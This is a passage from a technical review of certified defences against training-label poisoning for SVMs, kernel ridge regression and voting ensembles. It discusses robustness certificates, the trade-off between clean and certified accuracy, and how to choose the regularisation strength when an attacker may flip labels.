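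Splitting also has some theoretical support. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a learner trained on N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, a partition ensemble that uses the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. That factor can still matter in practice, since a factor of two is the difference between tolerating 500 flips and 1,000. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each training example in several ensemble members, in a fixed pattern.

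Levine and Feizi get their highest certified radius by giving each ensemble member a single training label. For the digits 1 and 7, they first group the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each member then predicts its own label if the test image is in the same cluster as its training image, and the opposite label otherwise. The ensemble has a clean accuracy of 95.5%, and every correct prediction is certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training labels.

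This ensemble is equivalent to a small-C SVM. If we set the similarity of two images to +1 when they are in the same cluster and −1 when they are not, the kernel-mean score equals the difference between the two vote counts. Every training point then contributes equally, up to sign, so no label is especially useful to an attacker. The radius falls short of the limit of n/2 only because about 4% of the labels disagree with the clustering. The method works here because the unlabelled images already separate into the right two groups, and the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

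### Voting over random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues certify a vote among least-squares classifiers, each trained on the full set after every label has been flipped at random with probability q. Suppose that the winning class gets a share p of the votes. With two classes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

The formula comes from comparing two distributions of random labels, one generated from the clean labels and one from the attacker's. Each flip adds (1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The prediction can withstand a larger divergence when the winning class has a larger share of the votes.

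When p is 0.99, the certificate covers four flips at q = 0.3 and 80 at q = 0.45. More noise makes each of the attacker's flips matter less, but it also makes the votes closer. The results on the digits 1 and 7 show this trade-off:

| Label flips | Certified accuracy, q = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, q = 0.45 | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.2% | 77.7% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
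| 500 | 74.7% | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.3% | 65.6% | 15.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.9% | 59.5% | 0.7% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the undefended network's accuracy, since a better attack could lower it further. On CIFAR-10, the best version of the vote reached 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared least squares with and without an ℓ2 penalty on the digits 1 and 7. With the penalty, the method certified far more flips, and certified accuracy was substantially higher at almost every budget. Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points, from almost 100% to 94.5%, a drop they call "slight" in one place and "moderate" in another.

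The penalty shrinks the weight the classifier gives to directions in which the features vary little. Without it, those directions can amplify small changes in the labels, so random flips split the vote. The evidence is limited because Rosenfeld and colleagues compared only one value of λ for each noise level, which they set with a formula. Regularisation made little difference on the ten-class tasks, and they suspect that their formula relied on a poor estimate of the noise.

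The certificate is incomplete, so some of the gain could come from a tighter bound rather than greater robustness. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their regularised classifier on the two digits, its accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the certified figure, so the bound was reasonably tight in that case. They report no such attack on the unregularised version.

### Bounding average loss instead of single predictions

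In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) bound how much an attacker can raise an SVM's average test loss, but they do not guarantee any particular prediction. Their attacker can add new training points, up to a fraction ε of the clean training set, but cannot alter existing ones. The defender discards points that lie too far from the centre of their labelled class, then minimises the hinge loss while keeping the length of the weight vector below a limit ρ. A smaller ρ means stronger regularisation.

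The bound starts from the average hinge loss on the clean training points, which should be close to the test loss. Adding the loss on the attacker's points can only increase this figure. For a fixed weight vector w, the attacker's best choice is to repeat the single worst point that the outlier filter allows. The total is therefore at most

(1/n) · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)) + ε · (largest hinge loss of any allowed point).

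Training minimises total loss over the allowed weight vectors w, so evaluating this expression at any allowed w gives a valid upper bound on the worst case. The algorithm searches for the w that gives the smallest bound. The worst points it finds during this search form an actual attack, which shows how tight the bound is.

Regularisation justifies the first step. With 13,007 training points, there is a 99% probability that the training and test losses differ by at most about 0.03·ρR for every weight vector of length up to ρ, where R is the largest length of any input. A smaller ρ therefore makes the clean training loss a more reliable estimate of the test loss, although too small a value raises the loss. The certificate remains approximate because it assumes that the filter removes no important clean points.

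The first experiments used a filter that knew the true class centres. When the attacker added 30% more points, the certified upper bound on test error was 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, but no attack raised the error above 4% on either dataset. On the IMDB film reviews, adding 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant word features gave the attacker more freedom.

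A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already be poisoned. Attackers can exploit this by adding points that move the estimated centres. By adding 30% more points, they raised the error on the two digits to 40%. With up to 5% added, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a low error. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that a small fraction of poisoned data can often defeat defences that filter out suspicious points.

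These percentages are not directly comparable to counts of label flips, because flipping a label amounts to removing one training point and adding another, and this attacker cannot remove points. Even when average error is bounded at 7%, the attacker can still choose which people or images make up that 7%.

### What the flip counts depend on

All the label-flip certificates above assume that the features are fixed and clean. Levine and Feizi also tested a version in which each member sees only the images in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, clean accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 44.5%, too low for a median certificate, which had been 392 flips. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, the median fell only from 645 to 509. The task is harder in this version because it also protects against added and deleted images and counts one flipped label as two changes.

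A classifier trained on a large dataset can still be vulnerable to label flips if its features are weak. Rosenfeld and colleagues used averaged pretrained word vectors as features for 25,000 IMDB reviews. At all but the two lowest noise levels, certified accuracy was below 50% at 100 flips, or 0.4% of the labels. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this task however many labels are flipped.

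Random label errors do much less damage than errors chosen by an attacker. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 20% of the labels in training sets of 8,000 images. A linear SVM's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.1% on MNIST and from 76.7% to 70.7% on Fashion-MNIST. On Dogfish, Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended network by choosing which training labels to flip separately for each test image. They could change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 labels. Their own classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the images.

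The kernel certificates hold only approximately for finite networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead combined EnsembleCert with Sosnin and others' bounds on gradient training. This combination certified clearly more than vote counting, but it needed so much computation that they tested it only on CIFAR-10, with linear ensemble members and the training data split into few parts.

The range of datasets is also narrow. The exact results for large training sets come from MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a label-flip certificate that scales to large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of research papers.

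## How much clean accuracy does strong regularisation cost?

In the only direct test, on CIFAR-10 with pretrained features, an SVM in the small-C regime remained competitive with SVMs at larger C. Clean accuracy can fall much more on other data. In the two-feature example below, strong regularisation lowers it from 98.7% to 84.4%, although rescaling the features recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy.

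### The direct test

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of C. They evaluated voting ensembles on CIFAR-10 with five-fold cross-validation. For single SVMs, they drew class-balanced training subsets of several sizes, using five random seeds per size, and tested each SVM on the whole test set.

In both experiments, accuracy stayed constant until C reached a threshold, then varied with C. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't tabulate them. It concludes that small C "may not be optimal for clean accuracy" but that performance "remains competitive".

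Mohgaonkar and colleagues left out MNIST because its threshold is so high, on the order of 100. A search over typical values of C would find no loss of clean accuracy, even if a much larger C gave a better classifier. Measuring the loss on MNIST would require training at C = 1,000 and above, which is possible.

Small problems provide weaker evidence. On one family of synthetic graphs with 20 labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues chose the smallest C whose cross-validation accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best. This gave C = 0.001 for six of the seven graph networks with one hidden layer, and C = 0.5 for the seventh, APPNP. Lowering C to 0.001 therefore reduced those six networks' cross-validation accuracy by at most one standard deviation. This is a loose standard because each of the four folds holds five labels, so a single mistake changes a fold's accuracy by 20 percentage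 points.

### What the flat part of the curve means

Below the threshold, changing C does not affect predictions, so clean accuracy is constant. Strong regularisation therefore lowers clean accuracy by the difference between this constant value and the highest accuracy reached at any C.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe these experiments as a study of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they measured only accuracy. Because exact certificates above the threshold do not scale to CIFAR-10, no one has plotted the full curve of certified accuracy against clean accuracy for an SVM on that dataset. Going below the threshold lets a computer find a proof quickly, but no one knows whether, at this scale, it also produces a more robust classifier than, say, ten times the threshold would.

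They argue that stronger regularisation improves certified robustness because a smaller C widens the margin and limits the influence of each training point. This is plausible on average, but in the earlier ridge regression example, stronger regularisation reduced a test point's certified radius from one flip to zero.

The missing curve could be plotted for ridge regression, because its certificate is exact at every λ. Mohgaonkar and colleagues already plot certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 ensembles at λ = 0.01 and λ = 10, and the value at zero flips is the clean accuracy. Repeating this at a dozen values of λ would show how much certified robustness is gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. Results from other methods suggest that the loss is real. Rosenfeld and colleagues' penalty lowered clean accuracy by about five points when classifying two digits, and Yadav and colleagues also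 found lower clean accuracy at large λ.

### Features with unequal spread

The kernel-mean classifier does badly when the difference between the class means is a poor guide to the best boundary. This can happen even with two independent, normally distributed features and classes of equal size:

| Feature | Mean in the positive class | Mean in the negative class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
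| 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Feature 2 is more informative than feature 1, because its class means are two standard deviations from zero and feature 1's are one. But feature 2's values are small, so it contributes little to a sum of raw inputs.

Write μ = (2, 0.2) for the mean of the positive class and Σ for the covariance matrix, which here has the variances 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal. A linear classifier with weights w has clean accuracy

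Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction inside is the separation: the average signed score divided by its standard deviation. The best weights are Σ⁻¹μ = (0.5, 20), with a separation of 2.24 and an accuracy of 98.7%. A linear SVM with weak regularisation approaches these weights as its training set grows. The kernel-mean classifier uses μ itself and almost ignores feature 2. Its separation is 1.01 and its accuracy 84.4%.

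Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the whole training set fixes this, raising the kernel-mean classifier's accuracy to 97.9%. Carmichael and Marron (2017) describe the general pattern in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*. Rescaling the data first turns an SVM that would have pointed along the difference between the class means into a different classical method, such as naive Bayes or Fisher's linear discriminant, depending on the rescaling.

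Rescaling each feature by its overall standard deviation keeps a label-flip certificate valid, because flipping labels does not change that standard deviation. Fisher's method instead uses the spread within each class, which does depend on the labels.

The loss of separation is also limited. Let R be the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. By Kantorovich's inequality, the kernel-mean classifier keeps at least a fraction 2√R/(1 + R) of the best possible separation. This lower bound is 0.8 when R = 4 and 0.1 when R = 400, as in the raw features above, where the classifier actually keeps 0.45.

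### Unequal class sizes

Without a bias term, the kernel-mean classifier compares sums of similarities, so a larger class has an advantage everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1), two positive training points at x = 0 and 20 negative ones at x = 2, the SVM at C = 0.6 has its boundary at x = 1, halfway between the classes, and classifies all 22 points correctly.

In the small-C regime, which here means C below about 0.049, the score at x = 0 is proportional to

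2 × 1 − 20 × 0.135 = −0.7.

The boundary has moved to x = −0.15, so the SVM now assigns x = 0 to the negative class, although two positive training points are there and the nearest negative one is two units away. Training accuracy is still 91%, even though the classifier gets every positive point wrong.

Dividing each class's sum by the class size moves the boundary back to x = 1. The score is then no longer linear in the labels, because a flip also changes the class sizes, but an exact certificate is still easy to compute. An attacker with r flips can split them between the two classes in only r + 1 ways. Each split determines the class sizes after the attack, so sorting the similarities within each class finds the worst labels to flip.

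With an unpenalised bias term, an SVM at small enough C predicts only the larger class. Carmichael and Marron proved that every training point ends up there once C falls below

1/(n·D²),

where n is the size of the larger class and D is the largest distance between two points of opposite classes. In their illustration, two well-separated clouds have 20 points each, and adding one point to one of them is enough to trigger the collapse. With D = 8, it would happen at any C below about 0.0007. The weights still point in a good direction, so the fault lies entirely in the bias.

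They also point out that at small C every point in the smaller class influences the SVM. An outlier in that class may have no influence at a moderate C but gain full weight as C falls, which can make accuracy drop suddenly.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Each one-against-the-rest SVM sees nine times as many negative examples as positive ones, but this imbalance affects all ten scores equally, so comparing them is fair. The subsets in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' test are also class-balanced. Their result is therefore no guide to fraud detection or medical screening, where one class may be a hundred times larger than the other. The ensemble experiments are slightly more demanding, because a part with 50 labels will not contain exactly five from each class.

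### Why good pretrained features reduce the cost

The same relative loss of separation costs very different amounts of accuracy, depending on how well the features separate the classes to begin with. With R = 4, the kernel-mean classifier may lose up to 20% of the separation:

| Best separation | Best accuracy | Accuracy after losing 20% of the separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
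| 4 | 99.997% | 99.93% |

Strong regularisation causes no visible loss of clean accuracy when the features are excellent, but it can lower accuracy by three to five points when they are weak. Pretraining helps reduce this loss. SimCLR matches altered copies of the same image, which suppresses differences such as cropping and colour that have little to do with the class. Images of the same class therefore tend to lie closer together, and the class means describe them better.

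The pretraining has in effect already found which directions in the data matter, which would otherwise require a larger C. The description "competitive" therefore applies only to an SVM on SimCLR features. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not repeat the test on raw pixels, where the class means are much less informative and the loss of accuracy should be larger.

Better inputs can raise both accuracy and robustness. In Sabanayagam and colleagues' experiments, the networks that used the links between nodes always had higher clean accuracy than the network that ignored them, and were also more robust against small numbers of flips. It is therefore worth checking whether better features or simple rescaling would remove the loss of accuracy from strong regularisation before accepting it.

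### When accuracy and robustness have to conflict

Some of the loss in clean accuracy would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. The theory of this unavoidable loss covers test-time perturbations but not label flips, and its main result can be derived from the two-feature model above.

An attacker with a Euclidean budget δ can lower the signed score by δ‖w‖, so certified accuracy is

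Φ((w·μ − δ‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights for that budget:

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, with κ chosen so that κ‖w‖ = δ.

At δ = 0 this is the clean-optimal classifier. As δ grows, κ grows too, and the weights turn from Σ⁻¹μ towards μ. Penalised training produces exactly this family of weights. With plenty of data and no bias term, ridge regression on n training points gives the weights for κ = λ/n, and a linear SVM gives them for some κ that depends on C. In this model, regularisation strength is therefore the right control for trading clean accuracy against robustness.

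| Classifier | κ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-optimal | 0 | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Kernel-mean, rescaled features | 0.015 | 97.9% | 78.2% |
| Optimal for δ = 0.2 | 0.146 | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| Kernel-mean, raw features | infinite | 84.4% | 81.8% |

The budget of 0.2 can cancel the average signal in feature 2, so a robust classifier has to rely more on feature 1, which is noisier. This lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises certified accuracy by 16 points. A non-linear classifier could not avoid this trade-off, because linear classifiers are optimal under attack for two Gaussian classes of equal size. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) credits this result to earlier work.

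The raw kernel-mean classifier is worse than the third row in both columns. Its weights are the best choice only as the budget approaches ‖μ‖, about 2.01 here, where the attacker can move both class means to the same point and no classifier does better than guessing. At any smaller budget, the small-C regime is over-regularised in this model. Compared with the optimum, the rescaled version loses less than one point of clean accuracy and gains 11 points of certified accuracy.

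The clean-optimal and robust-optimal weights coincide if every feature has the same variance, because adding κ to equal variances does not change the direction of w. More generally, they coincide whenever μ is an eigenvector of Σ. In these cases, optimising for robustness to Euclidean perturbations does not reduce clean accuracy. Given enough data, every C leads to the same direction, so strong regularisation changes neither clean accuracy nor robustness.

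### Small changes to every feature

Clean accuracy and robustness still conflict when the features have equal variances if the attacker can change every feature by up to δ. The attacker can then lower the signed score by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) uses this formula to find the optimal classifier. Its weights come from soft-thresholding the mean μ, which moves each entry towards zero by δ and sets entries smaller than δ in absolute value to zero.

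Suppose one feature has mean 1 in the positive class, 25 others have mean 0.2, and all have variance 1. The weights that maximise clean accuracy equal the mean vector μ, and they give a clean accuracy of 92.1% and a certified accuracy of 71.4% at δ = 0.2. Soft-thresholding drops all 25 weak features, which lowers clean accuracy to 84.1% and raises certified accuracy to 78.8%.

With enough data, an SVM's weight vector points along μ at every C, so changing C leaves the SVM at 92.1% and 71.4%. Reaching the other classifier requires a different penalty, such as the sum of the absolute weights. The two optima coincide only if all the non-zero entries of μ have the same size, since soft-thresholding then leaves their proportions unchanged.

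### Unequal classes and a moving threshold

Dobriban and colleagues show that a conflict also arises from class sizes, even with equal variances and Euclidean attacks. Let π be the share of positive examples. With unit variances, the clean-optimal classifier predicts the positive class when

x·μ > ½·ln((1 − π)/π).

For a perturbation budget δ, the optimal robust threshold is the standard optimal threshold divided by 1 − δ/‖μ‖. The direction of the weights stays the same. Both thresholds are zero when the classes are equal in size; otherwise, the robust threshold lies further towards the smaller class.

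Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the result with ‖μ‖ = 1, 20% positive examples and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Positive examples recognised without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-optimal | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Robust-optimal | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| No bias term | 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84% |
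| Always negative | none | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The robust-optimal classifier's clean accuracy is only 2.5 points lower than the clean-optimal one's, and its certified accuracy is 2.2 points higher, but it recognises barely half as many positive examples. If the positive class is a disease, the extra missed cases outweigh the gain in certified accuracy, and neither accuracy figure shows them.

The third row describes a linear SVM without a bias term, which reaches neither optimum. Adding a constant feature of 1 to every input moves the small-C threshold to 0.6 and restores clean accuracy to 88.7%. This recovery is partly luck, because a constant of 2 would move the threshold to 2.4 and give a clean accuracy of only 81.6%.

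With three classes, the classifier with the best accuracy under attack may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes in a row, with 30% of the examples in the middle class and 35% in each outer one. If the attack budget is large enough, the optimal robust classifier never predicts the middle class, so its clean accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The switch is abrupt, and a slight change in the class proportions can trigger it.

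### Limited data and flexible classifiers

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) derives clean and robust accuracy for two Gaussian classes with general covariance. Adversarial training can help or hurt, depending on the type of perturbation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. When data is limited, regularisation can improve both accuracies by reducing error in the estimated means and variances, as long as it is not too strong.

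Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study linear classifiers with a squared norm penalty in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, letting the numbers of features and training points grow in a fixed ratio. They split the error under attack into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of points that are classified correctly but that the attacker can push across the boundary. If the labels contain no noise and the inputs are rescaled to equal variance, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 18 degrees therefore gives a clean accuracy of 90%.

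In their model, a classifier can defend some directions without losing accuracy, but must trade accuracy for robustness in others. If all features are of one type, every kind of adversarial training performs equally well once data are plentiful, which matches the equal-variance case above. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to attacks that change the prediction but not the true class.

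When no linear classifier fits the data well, a more flexible one can keep the loss of clean accuracy small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the boundary of an optimally robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. For an adversarial budget δ, the largest distance between the two boundaries is at most of order √δ, or of order δ if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. Up to a constant, a budget of 0.01 moves the boundary by at most 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The theorem assumes that the classifier can take any shape. The kernel-mean classifier does not meet this assumption because its kernel and training labels completely determine its boundary, which can be far from the most accurate one even when the budget is zero.

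## How should the regularisation strength be chosen when certified robustness matters?

People usually use cross-validation to choose the C with the highest clean accuracy, without considering robustness. Cross-validation can also measure certified accuracy at each C. But an attacker who flips training labels can also influence the choice of C, and label-flip certificates do not cover that. Keeping C below the small-C threshold avoids this problem, because the threshold depends only on the inputs.

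### Cross-validation for clean accuracy

In k-fold cross-validation, we split the training set at random into k equal parts, called folds. For each candidate C, we train k classifiers, each on all but one fold, and test each classifier on the fold left out. Every training point is tested once, and the share classified correctly estimates clean accuracy at that C. We then retrain on the whole training set using the C with the highest estimated accuracy.

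A Gaussian kernel adds a second setting, the width σ. Searching every combination of seven values of C and five widths with five-fold cross-validation takes 175 training runs. The two settings need tuning together because the width changes how strongly a given C regularises. As σ grows, all similarities approach 1 and the small-C threshold falls towards 1/n. As σ shrinks, the kernel matrix approaches the identity matrix and the threshold rises towards 1. With 1,000 distinct training points, C = 0.1 is below the threshold for a very narrow kernel but about 100 times the threshold for a very wide one.

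It therefore makes sense to set the grid relative to the threshold, for example at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times its value. Values below the threshold would all produce the same classifier.

### Scoring each setting by certified accuracy

To include robustness, we also compute the certified radius of every held-out point, which gives the certified accuracy at each C for a chosen budget. Here are invented results for a linear SVM with 500 training points and a Euclidean budget of 0.5:

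| C | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.0% | 51% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 58% |
| 1 | 92.6% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 84.0% | 71% |

Choosing C by ordinary cross-validation gives C = 10, while choosing it by certified accuracy gives C = 0.1. We can discard C = 100 and C = 0.01, because for each of them another setting has both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. The other three settings are reasonable, and the best choice among them depends on how likely an attack is.

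If a share p of inputs comes from an attacker who stays within the budget, overall accuracy is at least (1 − p) times the clean accuracy plus p times the certified accuracy. This lower bound is highest at C = 10 if p is below 3.5%, at C = 1 if p is between 3.5% and 30%, and at C = 0.1 if p is above 30%. For label flips, p would be the probability that someone has tampered with the training set.

When p cannot be estimated, a simpler rule is to set the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy and choose the C with the highest certified accuracy within that limit. A limit of one percentage point gives C = 1. Each clean accuracy comes from 500 held-out predictions and has a standard error of about one point, which is too imprecise to show a difference in clean accuracy between C = 10 and C = 1. The 11-point difference in certified accuracy is much too large for chance to explain.

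The budget should be fixed before anyone looks at the results, since the best C can depend on it. The chosen setting should then be evaluated on a fresh test set, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

The second column is quick to compute exactly for a linear classifier under test-time perturbations and for kernel ridge regression under label flips, but for an SVM under label flips this is true only below the small-C threshold. Incomplete certificates are risky here because using them may mean choosing a setting only because it is the easiest to certify.

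Label-flip budgets also need adjusting for the size of each training set in cross-validation. With 1,000 labels and five folds, each classifier trains on 800 labels, so a budget of ten flips on the full set becomes eight. Results with the adjusted budget are only estimates for comparing settings, and the final classifier needs its own certificates.

### Using the small-C threshold

For an SVM without a bias term, the procedure is:

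1. Choose the kernel and its width without using the labels. A common choice for σ is the median distance between training points.
2. Compute the kernel matrix of the full training set, add up the absolute values in each row, and call the largest total M.
3. Set C slightly below 1/M, to allow for rounding errors.
4. Estimate clean and certified accuracy at this C by cross-validation.
5. Run ordinary cross-validation over larger values of C, and compare the best clean accuracy with the figure from step 4.

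The difference in step 5 is the clean accuracy given up to get the fast exact certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a small difference on CIFAR-10, but it may be large on other data.

Step 2 has to use the full training set because a C that meets the condition on a fold's training data may fail it on the full data. The fold's kernel matrix is the full matrix with some rows and columns deleted, which can lower the absolute row sums but never raise them, so any C that meets the condition on the full data also meets it on every fold. In the four-point example, leaving out (2,0) lowers the largest row sum from 10 to 3, which raises the threshold from 1/10 to 1/3, so C = 0.2 is small enough for the remaining three points but not for all four.

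For the same reason, we shouldn't read the threshold off a plot of cross-validated accuracy. With five folds and fairly even similarities, the flat part of the curve extends about 25% beyond the true threshold. Accuracy can also stay constant after the classifier has begun to change. Adding training points can increase the row sums, so C then needs checking again.

Below the threshold, C no longer matters, but the kernel width still affects robustness. Suppose a test point has one positive training point at distance 1, five more at distance 2 and nothing else nearby. With σ = 0.5, the nearest point supplies 99% of the score, so flipping its label changes the prediction. With σ = 2, it supplies 23%, and an attacker must flip three labels. A wider kernel spreads influence over more labels, though one that is too wide makes the classes harder to tell apart.

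### When the attacker can influence the tuning

A label-flip certificate treats C as fixed. If cross-validation chose C using the training labels, flipping some of them might lead to a different C, which the certificate does not cover.

For example, suppose a test point is classified as +1 at C = 0.1 and as −1 at C = 10, and both predictions are certified against up to three label flips. Cross-validation on the true labels selects C = 0.1 by a narrow margin. If flipping one label makes it select C = 10 instead, the prediction changes to −1, even though both certificates are correct.

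Such narrow margins are likely in small training sets. With 20 labelled points, each accounts for five percentage points of cross-validated accuracy. Flipping a point's label turns a correct held-out prediction into an apparent mistake, or the reverse, and changes the training data for all the other folds.

The defender usually sees the labels only after the attack. If the attacker flipped at most three labels, a certificate for three flips around the observed labels also covers the true ones. But the certificate holds only for the C that cross-validation chose from the altered labels, and cross-validation on the true labels might have chosen a different C.

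If cross-validation picks from a fixed list, we can close this gap by certifying the prediction at every value on the list. If all the classifiers agree on the prediction and their smallest certified radius is r, then no set of r or fewer flips can change the prediction, whichever value cross-validation chooses.

This is practical for kernel ridge regression, which has an exact certificate at every λ. In the earlier example with the test point (10,3), the certified radius was one at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 8, so the guaranteed radius when tuning over these two values is zero. For an SVM, all values of C below the threshold count as one entry on the list, but each value above it needs its own certificate.

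A trusted validation set only partly protects the choice of regularisation strength, because the candidate classifiers are still trained on labels that the attacker may have flipped. To remove the attacker's influence on the choice completely, the defender has to tune with trusted training and validation data, or use a rule that ignores the labels.

The small-C threshold is such a rule, provided that the decision to use it also ignores the labels. If someone follows the five steps above but switches to a larger C whenever the loss of accuracy exceeds two points, the choice depends on the labels again, and an attacker could flip labels to push the measured loss above two points. Step 5 is safe if it only reports the loss of accuracy, or if the decision is based on a separate, trusted dataset.

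### How published certificates chose C

Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C by four-fold cross-validation on the labelled nodes, whose labels their attacker can flip. On most real graphs they took the C with the best accuracy. On seven-class Cora-ML and the synthetic graphs, they took the smallest C whose accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best. Their certificates are exact for a network whose C was fixed in advance, but they do not cover an attack on the cross-validation.

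Choosing C by cross-validation for each network is a reasonable way to study network designs, but it complicates comparisons between them. On the two-class Citeseer graph, the chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2.5. The collective certificate against one flip guaranteed 81% of predictions for GCN Skip-PC, which used C = 0.075, and 66% for the ordinary GCN, which used 0.1 or 0.75 depending on how it normalised the graph. Some of that difference may come from regularisation rather than network design. Using the same C everywhere would not isolate the effect of design, because each network has a different kernel. Reporting each C as a multiple of the network's small-C threshold would make the comparison easier to interpret.

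Gosch and colleagues fixed C at 0.01 on synthetic graphs so that experiments would be comparable, and used four-fold cross-validation on real ones. An attacker cannot influence a value fixed in advance. Cross-validation is still vulnerable in their setting, because the attacker changes features instead of labels and the kernel depends on those features. For the same reason, the row-sum threshold is no longer safe. The defender would need a C small enough for every kernel matrix that the attacker could produce.

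### Relearning the setting on poisoned data

Retuning after an attack can also help the defender. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who adds points with arbitrary features and labels to the training set. Earlier attacks of this kind usually kept the regularisation strength λ constant, however much poisoned data the attacker added. Here the defender relearns λ, and the attacker knows how. Each side has its own goal:

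- The defender chooses λ to minimise the loss on a small, trusted validation set.
- The attacker chooses the poisoned points to maximise the error on a set of target points.

Both outcomes depend on the same trained weights, which minimise the regularised loss on the clean and poisoned points together. If the attacker aims to raise the validation loss itself, the two sides are playing a minimax game.

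A grid search over λ would require a full training run for each value. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead estimate how the validation loss changes with λ and with each poisoned point by differentiating through a limited number of training steps. They then adjust λ to lower the loss and the poisoned points to raise it. This method can stop at a local optimum, so a stronger attack may exist.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on datasets including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A constant regularisation strength λ lowered accuracy when there was no attack if it was too high, and left the classifier fragile under attack if it was too low. When λ was relearned, it rose as the attacker added more poisoned points, which reduced the damage. The researchers conclude that experiments with a constant λ make classifiers look more vulnerable than they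 are.

This is consistent with the earlier warning about tuning, because the attacker cannot alter their validation set. A λ that fits the poisoned points too closely does badly on trusted data, so the defender moves away from it. Ordinary cross-validation on poisoned data lacks this safeguard because some of the held-out points are poisoned too, so a classifier can score well by fitting the poison.

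The results also concern average error under particular attacks, so they do not guarantee any single prediction. They are still a practical reason to set aside some trusted data for validation. That data must represent the real data well, because a poor validation set limits how good the chosen λ can be.

### Regularisation that adapts to the noise

Another option is a training method that needs less tuning. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train a kernel model for regression, where the target y is a number instead of a class. During training, an adversary may move each point by up to ε′ in the kernel's feature space. The worst-case squared error then has the closed form

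(|y − f(x)| + ε′‖f‖)².

Kernel ridge regression instead adds the squared norm outside the bracket. The difference matters because the effective penalty now depends on how well the model fits. Ribeiro and colleagues solve the problem by repeating a weighted ridge regression and updating its weights and penalty after each round. With the loss averaged over the training points, their update amounts to

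λ = ε′² + ε′ · (average of |y − f(x)|) / ‖f‖.

Noisier data produce larger errors, which raise λ automatically. For example, with ε′ = 0.05 and ‖f‖ = 2, an average error of 0.2 gives λ = 0.0075 and an average error of 1 gives λ = 0.0275.

The default ε′ is proportional to 1/√n, so it can be set without knowing the noise level. If the kernel is normalised, like the Gaussian, and can represent the true function, the theoretically recommended λ for ridge regression is proportional to (s/B)/√n, where s is the noise level and B is the function norm of the true function. The update formula gives roughly this λ without requiring s or B.

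Ribeiro and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average squared difference between the learned and true functions at the training points. The table gives the leading terms of these bounds for large n, as multiples of B²/√n, taking both ε′ and the untuned λ as exactly 1/√n:

| Noise ratio s/B | Ridge, ideal λ | Ridge, λ = 1/√n | Feature-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.04 | 0.32 |
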